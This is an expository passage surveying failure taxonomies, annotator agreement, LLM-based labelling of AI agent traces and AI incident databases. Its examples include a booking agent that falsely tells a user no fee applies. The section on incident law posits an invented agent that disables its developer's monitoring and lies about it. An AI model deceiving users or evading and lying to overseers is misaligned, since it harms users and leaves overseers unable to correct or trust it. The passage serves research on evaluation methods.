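The best evidence for the original 19 categories comes from *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), including Shappell and Wiegmann. They had 125 safety professionals from two-day training workshops classify 95 causes already extracted from accident reports, five for each category. The participants did this straight after training and again two weeks later. Ergai and colleagues found HFACS reliable on both tests, and participants agreed with their own earlier answers slightly more than with one another.

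Some categories did worse than the overall result suggests. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013), a dissertation that tested 125 coders on 95 causes, names five that fell below the minimum threshold for agreement: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation. The last three are among the four supervision categories. The first two matter more, because crew errors dominate most accident databases, but they made up only ten of the 95 causes in the test. They would make up a much larger share in a real set of accidents, so overall agreement would probably be lower.

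The same five categories were also unreliable when coders repeated the task. If each coder had consistently applied their own definition, their answers would have matched their earlier ones. Either the category boundaries were unclear even to a single reader, or the extracted descriptions contained too little information to determine the label.

Nikki Olsen, a safety researcher, tested HFACS under conditions closer to those of a small organisation. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), a group of military air traffic controllers and a group of human factors specialists trained themselves with a workbook, read 14 incident reports and coded the findings. Agreement on the categories was similarly low in both groups, so neither the specialists' knowledge of human error nor the controllers' knowledge of the work gave a clear advantage.

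Olsen's doctoral research then looked for causes of low agreement across more than 20 classification systems in six industries. According to a summary by UNSW, the Australian university where Olsen did the work, the recommendations included designing each system for one field, limiting its size and removing psychological and bias-causing terms. Olsen applied the recommendations to the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS, and reliability rose by more than 20 per cent at every level. The changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. But the advice about psychological terms fits the helicopter case, where the aviators had to choose among words for a pilot's state of mind.

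The American armed services kept their nanocodes but changed the instructions for using them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) has investigators establish all the causes before looking at any codes. They then answer a series of questions, such as whether the act was an error or a known deviation from the rules, to narrow the codes to a short list. They must also write a statement of the evidence for every code they choose. These changes are a sensible response to the problem O'Connor found, since investigators no longer have to consider every code at once.

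Other parts of the guide could improve agreement but reduce accuracy. It advises investigators to be willing to drop contentious codes, although a contentious code may describe the most important cause. It also states that every unsafe act has at least one precondition in the individual, so a count of preconditions will partly reflect that rule. Contrary to the Air Force's 2015 decision on minor accidents, the U.S. Department of Defense guide says near misses and low-severity mishaps deserve the same rigour as severe ones, because they often involve the same latent failures.

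### Software defects

Orthogonal Defect Classification, IBM's scheme for sorting defects by how they are fixed, has a more specific purpose than HFACS. Each class indicates a stage of development that may need attention. A "function" defect points to design, an "assignment" defect to coding, and an "algorithm" defect to the detailed planning in between. A programmer can fix an algorithm defect by rewriting a routine without changing the design.

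Managers can track how the mix of defect classes changes. Function defects should become rarer as testing proceeds. If testers still find many of them shortly before release, the team probably began testing with an unfinished design, and fixing the defects one at a time won't solve that. But if programmers label these defects as "algorithm", managers will look for the problem in the wrong stage of development.

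Chillarege and colleagues expected programmers to classify defects accurately because they would have just made the repair. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) tested this belief at a German company that was writing a data analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Two inspectors read each piece of code separately, recorded the defects they found and assigned each to one of 11 classes. The defects had not yet been repaired, so the inspectors had to classify them from the code alone. They met afterwards to agree on a final list. Three people took part, in two different pairs.

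Kappa was 0.66 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second. Developers had said that "data" and "assignment" defects were hard to tell apart. When El Emam and Wieczorek merged these two classes, kappa rose to 0.73 for the first pair and didn't change for the second. They suggested either merging the classes permanently or defining "data" more clearly. But they had added the "data" class because they believed it called for a different response.

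These are good scores, with two qualifications. About two-thirds of the defects that both members of the second pair found were documentation defects, such as missing comments, which are probably easy to recognise, so only 14 defects tested the other classes. More importantly, kappa could cover only defects that both inspectors in a pair had found. There were 99 of these for the first pair and 41 for the second, less than a quarter of the 605 defects the two pairs logged. The inspectors specialised in different kinds of defect, so two people who agreed well about labels would still have produced very different lists.

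El Emam and Wieczorek checked whether leaving out defects that an inspector had missed could have inflated the agreement scores. They ran 1,000 simulations in which each inspector's classifications of the missed defects followed the pattern of the ones they had made. Average kappa was 0.80 for the first pair and 0.76 for the second, and it almost never fell below 0.6. This is reassuring only if the inspectors would have classified the missed defects in the same way, and those defects may also have been harder for them to classify.

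In a larger experiment, participants had to classify defects but didn't have to find them. Falessi and Cantone, in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (2006), gave 112 second-year students 24 short pieces of code, each containing one planted defect with the fix marked in a comment. After six hours of training, the students had up to three hours to assign the defects to six classes. Falessi and Cantone deliberately included several training examples that closely resembled some of the defects and none that resembled others.

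| Similar examples in training | Students who chose the most common answer | Chance that two students disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 60% |
| Two or more | 89% | 17% |

The large difference may not mean that trained students understood the classes better, since they may have recognised a defect from the lecture and remembered its label. The first row is a better guide to how they would handle a new kind of defect. In that row, two students disagreed more than half the time, even though they had only six classes to choose from and could see the fix. Students also seldom realised that a case was difficult. They gave a single answer that differed from the most common one about ten times as often as they gave two answers or none.

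Falessi and Cantone expected experienced professionals to approach full agreement, but they extrapolated this from the trend among students. They also had no reference answers, so a student who chose the most common class could still have been wrong. In an earlier study by Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin, eight people with at least a master's degree classified 30 defects, and the results also suggested that the labels might be subjective. Like Falessi and Cantone's students, these participants confused "algorithm" with "assignment" and with "checking", which covers missing or faulty tests of data.

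### Computer security flaws

In the 1970s, two American projects collected security flaws in operating systems and sorted them into categories. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* identifies the projects as RISOS, which had seven categories, and Protection Analysis. Their categories described general mistakes, such as failing to check a user's input or letting two operations interfere with each other. If the same mistakes recurred in different systems, developers could search for them systematically.

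Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a security taxonomy to work like the classification of animals, in which every specimen of a species goes in the same place. A researcher could then count the known flaws in each class and decide where to concentrate repairs. They applied both schemes from the 1970s and a newer one by the computer scientist Taimur Aslam to two well-known flaws. Each flaw could go in more than one class under all three schemes.

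One of the flaws was in xterm, a program that displays a command window on Unix computers. Xterm could save a record of the session in a file that the user named. Because it ran with an administrator's powers, it first checked whether the user had permission to write to that file, and then opened the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file. Xterm would then write the attacker's text into the password file, which the attacker had no permission to change.

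Bishop and Bailey showed that the correct class in the Protection Analysis scheme depends on which part of the system the analyst considers and in how much detail.

| Point of view | What went wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The xterm program | The file behind the name changed between the check and the opening | Improper change |
| The attacker's program | It could delete the connection between the name and the original file | Improper deallocation or deletion |
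| The operating system | Checking and opening were two steps when they should have been one | Improper indivisibility |
| The operating system, treating the directory as a single object | One program read the directory while another was changing it | Improper sequencing |
| The overall design | The attacker could write in that directory at all | Improper choice of initial protection domain |

All five descriptions are true, so more careful reading wouldn't lead analysts to the same class. Training would help only if it taught them all to take the same point of view. A codebook could do this more directly by stating which component to consider and at what level of detail. For the flight-booking failure, it could tell annotators to describe what the agent did wrong and ignore faults in the fee service.

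Classifying flaws from a fixed point of view makes labels more repeatable but hides other repairs. Someone who classifies the xterm flaw only from the program's side may never consider restricting the directory. In *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop proposed breaking each vulnerability into small "primitive conditions" instead. For xterm, these might be that the program checks the file and opens it in separate steps, that the attacker can change what the file name refers to, and that the program has privileges the attacker lacks. Preventing any one of these conditions would stop the attack, and an analyst doesn't have to decide which is the real flaw. Analysts could still disagree about how finely to divide the conditions.

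Martin, Christey and Jarzombek proposed the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), now the standard list of software weaknesses, in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (2005). The research organisation MITRE had by then catalogued about 13,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities. They criticised earlier taxonomies as too narrow or too theoretical to cover the flaws in real products. Their draft started from more than 1,400 reported vulnerabilities and had 290 types of weakness in 28 groups. They admitted that they had sorted the groups only in "the most obvious and expeditious manner".

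Martin and colleagues also avoided the word "vulnerability" for their types, because people disagreed about how much risk a problem had to pose to count as one. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* gives another reason to classify flaws. Developers of high-security systems want to find a flaw even if other parts of the system prevent attackers from exploiting it, because an update could expose it.

The 2005 plan had three tiers so that each audience could use its own level of detail: hundreds of specific types for researchers and makers of code-checking tools, 25 to 50 groups for developers, and five to ten broad classes for managers and general discussion. The present CWE has more than 900 weaknesses. Its entries have labelled levels of abstraction and can belong to several broader categories, and researchers and developers can browse them under different groupings. Some entries are composites, which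 describe several weaknesses that must occur together.

CWE allows a flaw to have several correct descriptions, so it does not give each flaw the single position that Bishop and Bailey wanted. Analysts who report a vulnerability still have to choose an entry. For the xterm flaw, one analyst might choose the entry for a change between check and use, while another might choose the entry for following a link to the wrong file. Having both entries makes CWE more complete than the older schemes, but counts of either one still depend on the analyst.

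### Finding a failure before naming it

The studies of annotators differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one condition.

| Study | Coders | Categories | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai and colleagues | 125 professionals, two-day workshop | 19 | Causes already extracted |
| O'Connor | 123 aviators, two hours of practice | 147 | Accounts of accidents |
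| *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* | Controllers and specialists, workbook | 19 | Incident reports with findings |
| El Emam and Wieczorek | Three inspectors | 11 | Unmarked code |
| Falessi and Cantone | 112 students, six hours of training | 6 | Code with marked defects |

Coders generally agree more when there are fewer categories. In Ergai's dissertation, they agreed more about the four levels of HFACS than about the 19 categories within them. But the students struggled even with six classes when a defect was unfamiliar, so a short list doesn't make up for unclear boundaries. A hierarchy partly solves this, because researchers can publish detailed labels and report agreement at each level, so that readers know how much detail the labels can support.

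The evidence on training favours worked examples over general expertise. Students improved greatly on defects that resembled ones they had seen, while Olsen's human factors specialists agreed with one another no better than the controllers did. This also suggests that examples in a codebook will help most with failures like those its authors already know, and least with the new failures that another team might want to classify.

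When coders have to find the causes themselves, they can also disagree about what the causes are, as the inspectors' different lists of defects show. Giving coders the causes doesn't guarantee good agreement. Olsen's participants coded findings from the reports and still agreed poorly, perhaps because a workbook prepared them less well than a two-day workshop would have, or because the findings were less clear than the causes Ergai selected.

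Annotators who label an AI agent's trace with a taxonomy such as MAST have to find the failures and name them, and they can disagree at either step. A research team could separate these two sources of disagreement by giving one group the full traces and another group the same traces with the failed passages marked. If the second group agreed much more often, improving the instructions for finding failures would help more than further rewriting the definitions. If both groups agreed equally poorly, the definitions would be the more likely problem.

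## Labelling failures with language models

At 20 minutes per trace, one person would need about 550 hours to label the 1,642 traces in the final MAST dataset. Researchers therefore give most of this work to an LLM annotator, a large language model prompted to assign the categories. If the model misapplies a definition, it may repeat the mistake in every trace.

### From a prompt to a failure profile

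The prompt usually contains the trace, the codebook's definitions and a few labelled examples. The model returns a label for each category that applies, with a short reason or quotation. In the flight case, it might return "fabricated information" and quote the agent's note that no fee applies.

Some prompts give the annotator evidence from outside the trace. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the annotator also sees the program that checked the agent's result and a reference solution. The annotator may choose up to three categories and must cite evidence for each. Fei and colleagues have their annotator examine an agent's code and logs as well as its final report, because the report may describe a method the agent never ran.

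Researchers then convert each model's label counts into percentages, which form its failure profile. In *UniACE*, "reasoning deficit" accounts for 71.6 per cent of the labels for Qwen3-235B and 52.1 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash. Because these are shares of labels, they don't establish that faulty reasoning affected a larger share of Qwen's failed runs.

Suppose two models each fail 100 runs, and each shows faulty reasoning in 60 of them. The annotator assigns 20 other labels to the first model's runs and 60 to the second's. Faulty reasoning then makes up 75 per cent of the first model's labels but only 50 per cent of the second's, although it affected the same number of runs. The percentages also don't show how often each model failed, so a model with ten failures can have the same profile as one with 500. Reporting the number of runs with each label, the number of failed runs and the total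 number of runs would avoid both problems.

A model that can tell whether a run failed may still be wrong about why. In *UniACE*, the judge's output scores on 300 runs agreed with human labels almost as closely as two humans agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.95, compared with 0.97). But this test did not cover the failure categories.

### How well MAST's annotator matched people

Cemri and colleagues tested their annotator, OpenAI's o1, on failure categories. They gave it each trace and the definitions of the 14 failure modes, with and without human-labelled examples, and compared its answers with human labels on held-out traces.

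| Measure | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: decisions that matched the human ones | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Recall: human labels that o1 also gave | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Precision: o1's labels that humans also gave | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Accuracy is high partly because most modes are absent from most traces. The figures imply that humans marked a mode as present in about 16 per cent of decisions, so an annotator that always answered "absent" would have an accuracy of about 0.84. Even with examples, o1 missed 23 per cent of the failures that humans had labelled, and about 17 per cent of the labels it assigned did not match a human label.

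These two kinds of error partly cancel out. o1 would assign about 92 per cent as many labels as the humans did, so the total could be nearly right even though many individual labels were wrong. The errors may not cancel within each mode, however, and the published scores don't show whether they do because they combine all 14 modes. Cemri and colleagues warn that automated annotators may confuse modes with similar symptoms.

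The test was also small. Humans labelled only 21 traces in the agreement studies, so the held-out set can't have been larger than that. At the rate implied by the scores, 21 traces would have about 46 human labels, or roughly three per mode. In the final dataset, 1,432 traces have labels only from o1.

The paper's introduction presents a second figure, 0.79, as part of the annotator's validation, on two systems that the team had not used to build MAST. The methods section instead describes it as agreement between humans on traces from those systems. If the methods section is right, the figure doesn't show how well o1 labels failures in new systems.

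Labelling errors can distort comparisons between models. Cemri and colleagues report that MetaGPT had 39 per cent fewer system design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only o1 labelled those traces. If o1 missed more failures in one model's traces than in the other's, the true gap could be larger or smaller. A human-labelled sample from each model would help to show which.

### Categories that people can apply and models cannot

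LLM annotators do better on some categories of failure than on others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared three models' labels with human majority votes on 200 cases. The models' labels closely matched the human votes on file reading, damage to the environment and excessive use of resources. The models did worse at judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

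*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined models compressed to use less memory. Two people agreed on the failure categories with a kappa of 0.906, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters then labelled 30,000 outputs. To check these labels, the researchers ran two independent LLM passes over 600 outputs. The passes agreed on 90.3 per cent of outputs in the "no failure" category, but on only 7.7 per cent for "overcounting" (needless calculation after reaching the right answer) and none for "confidence snowballing" (an early error that spreads unnoticed). The human kappa is good evidence that people can apply the definitions, but not that the Llama model's counts for those two categories are reliable.

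### A result that depended on the order of the tests

Beesetty compared how people and models labelled the same outputs. The study was originally meant to measure "compositional collapse", a failure in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted school-level mathematics problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records, of which 1,546 were failures. The annotator, Claude Sonnet 5, received the question, the correct answer and the model's output, judged whether the output was correct, and quoted any evidence it found for each failure mode.

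A simple classifier then assigned each failure to the first category it matched. It tested for collapse first, and collapse was the most common category in all twelve models.

Another category, "reasoning drift", covers solutions that begin correctly before a later step introduces an error that spreads. It overlaps with collapse. Suppose a taxi charges $2 per kilometre for the first ten kilometres and $1 per kilometre after that. If a model writes down both rates but then applies the $2 rate to the whole journey, the mistake counts as collapse because the model dropped something it had identified, and as drift because a later error spoiled a correct start.

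Half of the failures (775 of 1,546) had evidence for more than one category, and nearly all of these had evidence for both collapse and drift. When Beesetty tested for drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six test orders that could give different results, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent. Collapse was the most common category in three orders and drift in the other three.

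Beesetty withdrew the claim that collapse was the dominant failure. The study instead reports the share of each model's failures with any evidence of collapse. That share doesn't depend on the order, and it ranged from 50.0 to 90.2 per cent.

The order also affects some models more than others. The proportion of failures with evidence for several categories ranged from 10.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72.3 per cent for Neural-Chat-7b, and was generally higher for less accurate models. A comparison based on single labels is therefore least informative for the weakest models. Claude Sonnet 5's low figure is hard to interpret because the model labelled its own failures. Those failures may have been easier to classify, or the labels may have been biased in the model's favour.

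### Agreement about answers and disagreement about causes

Eleven native speakers, one per language, then read 179 of the outputs. They marked each answer right or wrong and, for the wrong ones, said whether the model had noticed an important detail and later lost or misapplied it. They did not see the category's name or the annotator's labels. Two other models judged the same outputs using the annotator's original prompt.

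| Compared with the original annotator | Kappa for correctness | Kappa for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

The native speakers judged 142 answers incorrect. For 72 of these (50.7 per cent), they and the annotator agreed on whether collapse had occurred. Chance alone would give 45.7 per cent agreement. The annotator reported collapse in 94 of these answers and the native speakers in 52.

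Either a vague category or a poor annotator could produce such poor agreement. To find out which, Beesetty asked a second native speaker of each language to judge the same 142 outputs. The second group answered "unclear" for 21 of them. On the other 121, the two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither set had a kappa above 0.094 with the annotator. People could apply the definition fairly consistently, so the category was not too vague to use.

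Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions the humans had received. Its kappa with the second human rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 outputs for which everyone gave a definite answer. It reported collapse in 44.3 per cent of these outputs, close to the human rate. Agreement between its new labels and those it had produced under the original prompt was only 0.197.

The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original prompt counted details that a model had "noticed or invented", while the human version counted only details it had noticed. Under the original prompt, the annotator had to look for evidence of every failure mode, which may have encouraged it to find some, whereas the humans answered one yes-or-no question. The humans had a worked example, which the original prompt lacked, and were not instructed to judge outputs against the reference answer, as the annotator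 was. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment shows that the instructions mattered but not which difference mattered most.

The 0.659 figure probably overstates how well people agree on difficult cases, because it leaves out the "unclear" answers. Counting all of those as collapse lowers it to 0.467. Both groups of humans and the model in the later experiment also read the same example, so they may all have learned the same narrow interpretation.

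### A translation error counted as a model failure

The annotator reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of humans did. Beesetty traced much of the gap to one round of questions, which contained only two problems. The ratio was 4.18 within that round and 1.17 outside it.

In the original English, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations of both problems leave out the spots. The reference answer includes Ibrahim's 702 puppies in the spotted total, which gives 801 out of 900, or 89 per cent. A model that correctly follows the Bengali or Chinese text gets 99 out of 900, or 11 per cent. None of the twelve models got the reference answer in either language.

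The annotator often treated the mismatch as a reasoning failure. Across 32 Bengali and Chinese outputs for these problems, it reported collapse 27 times, while the two human groups reported it four and eight times. One Chinese reviewer noted, without being asked about the translation, that the model had included Ibrahim's puppies in the total but not among the spotted ones, because the text didn't mention spots.

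An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation missed this error because every number was still there. It caught another error in a problem where eight apartments were vacant in each of five complexes. The Chinese version made every apartment vacant, which changed the answer from 40 to 500.

The translation errors don't explain all the disagreement. When the round about the puppies was excluded, kappa between the humans and the original annotator was still only 0.180. The faulty problems made the annotator seem far more likely than people to report collapse, but they had less effect on whether it chose the same outputs as people did.

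### How far the study's results extend

The 2,316 records cover only eight problem structures, all from school-level mathematics, and one failure mode, which Beesetty defined. Other subjects and taxonomies might give different results. Each language had one reviewer per round, so differences between languages could be due to differences between reviewers. Beesetty also reviewed the Telugu outputs in the first round.

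Comparisons between models can still be right when agreement about individual outputs is poor, because two annotators can flag different outputs and still rank the models in the same order. Beesetty's sample was too small to test this.

The study recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Reverse the order in which the classifier tests the categories. If the most common category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
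2. Report how often one failure fits several categories.
3. Have people label a sample that includes difficult cases.
4. If the model uses a category more often than people do, find the items responsible before reporting a bias.

The first two checks take almost no extra work because they use labels that researchers already have. For the third, researchers need to choose the sample with some care. Beesetty first had results from only six languages, in which the annotator and the humans reported collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1 and 58.6 per cent). The problem didn't show in this early sample because the reviewers who finished first happened to cover languages in which the models did well.

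### An audit that removed the evidence

Researchers can also label failures with fixed rules that a program applies to the trace. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied how agents' success changes when developers present the same tools in different ways. Their program checked seven rules in order and gave each failed run the label of the first rule it met. A run in which the agent made forbidden calls until it ran out of turns would be labelled "livelock", because that rule comes first, although the run might also meet the rule for "rejected and stuck". A program applies such rules consistently, but the number of failures under each label can still depend on the order of the rules.

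To check the labels, the researchers had three language models label 150 failed runs, after removing the original label, the name of the agent's model and other information that might influence the answer. At least two of the three models chose the same label in 88 per cent of runs.

None of the models ever chose "rejected and stuck" or "transaction handle", the label for a broken sequence of linked tool calls. The program had given one of these labels to 45 of the 150 runs, relying on technical flags that recorded rejected calls and broken transactions. The researchers had removed those flags along with the labels, so the result shows only that the models couldn't recover these two categories from the remaining evidence. It doesn't show whether the program had applied them correctly.

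For the other five categories, the program's label matched the majority in 77 per cent of the runs that had a majority. The audit could therefore have confirmed at most 81 of the 150 labels, or 54 per cent. A better audit would hide the program's conclusion but keep the record of which calls had failed.

The researchers used the labels only to compare overall patterns, not to interpret individual runs. This is safer if labelling errors are scattered across categories and models. If the labelling model regularly mistakes one category for another, the overall pattern will be wrong too.

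### Four models on the same traces

An annotator that has to find errors as well as classify them can also miss errors or divide them up differently. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studies "implicit failures", local errors that do not by themselves decide whether a task succeeds, such as an agent opening the wrong web page and then going back. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 1,828 traces for these errors and marked the step, responsible agent, type and severity of each one it found.

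Two people checked 45 of the traces. Of the 73 errors labelled by Gemini that both people reviewed, they both accepted 64 (87.7 per cent), and there were none that both rejected. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, but only five of these were found by both people. Agreement is easier to reach on Gemini's labels than on missed errors, because accepting an existing label takes less work than finding an error in a long trace.

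Huang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro annotate another 90 traces that Gemini had also labelled. At least three of the four models agreed on each of 174 errors, and Gemini had found 157 of these (90.2 per cent). But those 157 were only 69.2 per cent of the errors Gemini reported. At most one other model reported each of the remaining 70 or so.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as one error. If an agent sets the wrong date and then searches with it four times, one model may label one error and another may label four. Claude and GLM tended to mark smaller or repeated errors, while Gemini and DeepSeek were more selective. The number of errors per trace would therefore depend on the annotator, even if all four models interpreted the trace the same way. Huang and colleagues propose grouping repeated effects of one mistake under a common identifier.

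Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it may appear, because models can make the same mistake. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the original annotator, also a model, considerably more than with either human. Researchers using only those two models might have concluded that the labels were moderately reliable.

Another experiment in *MASIF* raises a question about the definition. In 100 runs per system, the researchers corrected the faulty step in individual implicit failures and let the agents continue. For MetaGPT on a set of multiple-choice questions, this turned 47.2 per cent of failed runs into successes, compared with 1.0 per cent when the runs resumed without a correction. If correcting one error makes a failed run succeed, that error arguably did decide the outcome, and Gemini should have excluded it. The corrections may instead have given the agents extra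 help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and the agents ran on a less capable model.

### Finding the source of a wrong label

When a person and an LLM annotator disagree, the cause may be the model, the prompt, the codebook or the test item. Beesetty's study includes a comparison for each of these possible causes.

| Possible source | What to compare | Result for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Annotating model | Different models with the same prompt and outputs | Kappa with the original annotator: 0.348 for DeepSeek and 0.049 for Qwen |
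| Prompt | The same model with different instructions | Kappa with the second human rose from 0.147 to 0.636 |
| Codebook | Two people who work independently from the same definitions | Kappa of 0.659 |
| Test item | Disagreement on different items, followed by a check of their wording | Annotator-to-human ratio of 4.18 in one round and 1.17 elsewhere |

The choice of model affected the labels under the original prompt. Claude reported collapse more often than the human labellers did, while Qwen reported it in only 13.2 per cent of failures, compared with about 41 per cent for the humans. Beesetty gave the human labellers' instructions only to Claude, so it is unclear whether they would have helped Qwen. Running one model twice with the same prompt would show how much its labels vary by chance.

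Researchers who repeatedly revise a prompt need new traces for the final test, as they do when they revise a codebook. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* revised its prompt over 14 rounds, using two human panels' labels for 182 failed runs. The panels' agreement with each other, 0.66, is a useful standard for judging the model's score.

If two people can't agree on how to label failures, a better prompt is unlikely to fix the model's labels, because researchers have no consistent human labels for the model to match. Definitions based on visible behaviour seem to help. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 mistakes by LLM judges into seven causes and agreed on 29, which the researchers attribute to "concrete, observable behaviors" in the definitions. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* reports agreement between humans separately from agreement between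 a human and a model, and treats the latter only as supporting evidence. Without this separation, readers can't tell whether low agreement comes from the codebook or the LLM annotator.

The comparisons overlap in practice. Beesetty's two prompts defined collapse slightly differently, so switching prompts also changed part of the codebook. A cleaner experiment would change the example or the form of the question while keeping the definition fixed, then change the definition while keeping the example and question form fixed.

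All these comparisons also require the annotators to see the same evidence. In Beesetty's study, the humans and the original annotator disagreed in only four cases about whether an answer was correct, and the text had been cut short in all four. In two of them, the reviewer's copy stopped before the model's final answer.

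## Classifying real-world AI incidents

People who classify real-world incidents rarely have a trace. They work from press reports, lawsuits, complaints and security disclosures, whose writers often couldn't see inside the AI system either. If the flight-booking failure became an incident, a newspaper might report the $180 charge and the agent's promise that the change was free. It probably wouldn't mention the empty field, because only someone with the trace could find it. An annotator could label the harm with some confidence but would have to guess the cause.

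### The AI Incident Database and its taxonomies

Editors of the AI Incident Database group reports of the same event under one incident number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it had more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. The latest incident number at the end of July 2026 was 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

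The database's editors first have to decide what counts as one event. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is unclear when this began or ended, and the editors could have recorded one incident or one for each family. A chatbot with millions of users can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and one proposal for the database is to treat such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. The number of incidents therefore doesn't measure how many failures occurred or how many people were harmed.

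The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a taxonomy of harms for the AI Incident Database. Under CSET's definition, an incident involves AI harm only if some entity experienced a harm that annotators can link directly to an AI system's behaviour. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks. The charts also show that the definition excludes a larger share of incidents in some sectors than in others. Six of the 15 incidents in education meet it, compared with 14 of the 16 in law enforcement. An analyst who counted only incidents that meet the definition would therefore find more than twice as many in law enforcement as in education, although the totals are nearly equal.

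Another scheme, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), deals with causes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, have annotators start with the system's purpose, which reports nearly always reveal. The annotators then infer the system's technology and finally the technical causes of the incident. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if it is only likely.

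In one incident, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The press reports describe the mistranslation but don't establish its cause, so annotators use earlier translation failures and experts' knowledge of such systems to propose possible causes, such as limited training data.

Pittaras and McGregor first tried this on 41 incidents. Their percentages and averages imply 304 labels, of which 148 were "known". If all 49 labels for goals were known, only 39 per cent of the labels for technologies and causes were. Looking up similar incidents also makes the method somewhat circular. If annotators use earlier translation failures to explain a new one, and analysts later find that translation systems tend to fail for the same reason, that finding will partly be a result of the procedure. Analysts can reduce this problem by counting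 only "known" labels.

The third scheme uses the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories, which merge other people's lists of risks. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model, Claude Sonnet, assigns them. The model first summarises the incident reports, lists the harms and chooses the categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm without seeing the original reports, because commentary in them had contributed to wrong ratings. Without the reports, the second step can't recover a harm that the first one missed.

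The database hosts several taxonomies because it does not claim to offer "one canonical source of truth", according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Sidhu and colleagues add that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

Coverage is a bigger practical problem. In 2024, 214 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, each less than a third of the database. A study of which causes lead to which harms would have needed incidents with both sets of labels, so it could have used at most 188. Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy covers the full database. The MIT categories come closest, since Mylius processed the whole dataset as of April 2025. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* now reports 1,600 classified incidents.

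### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" lists similar harms but sets a higher threshold. For example, harm to property must be "serious". Neither definition includes near misses.

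California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

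The table applies these definitions to three invented cases.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD incident | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flight agent costs the user $180 | Yes | Arguably, as harm to property | No | No |
| The user stops the charge in time | Yes, as near harm | No | No | No |
| An agent disables its developer's monitoring and lies about it, but harms nobody | Only if editors see a near harm | No | No | Yes, if it meets the conditions on testing and catastrophic risk |

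In the third case, the duty to report depends on whether the agent was deceptive, which is hard to establish even with a full trace. The developer also holds most of the evidence. If it concludes that the agent was confused, it may decide it has nothing to report.

The OECD distinguishes incidents from "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its public monitor finds both by grouping news articles about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In one case, the monitor's AI-generated assessment classified an AI pilot for an unmanned combat jet as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. A count that combines the two categories will therefore include some products that have never failed.

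Reports required by law won't soon replace the press as a source, because the laws cover only the most serious cases. Atherton, an editor of the database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

### Agreement about harms, causes and severity

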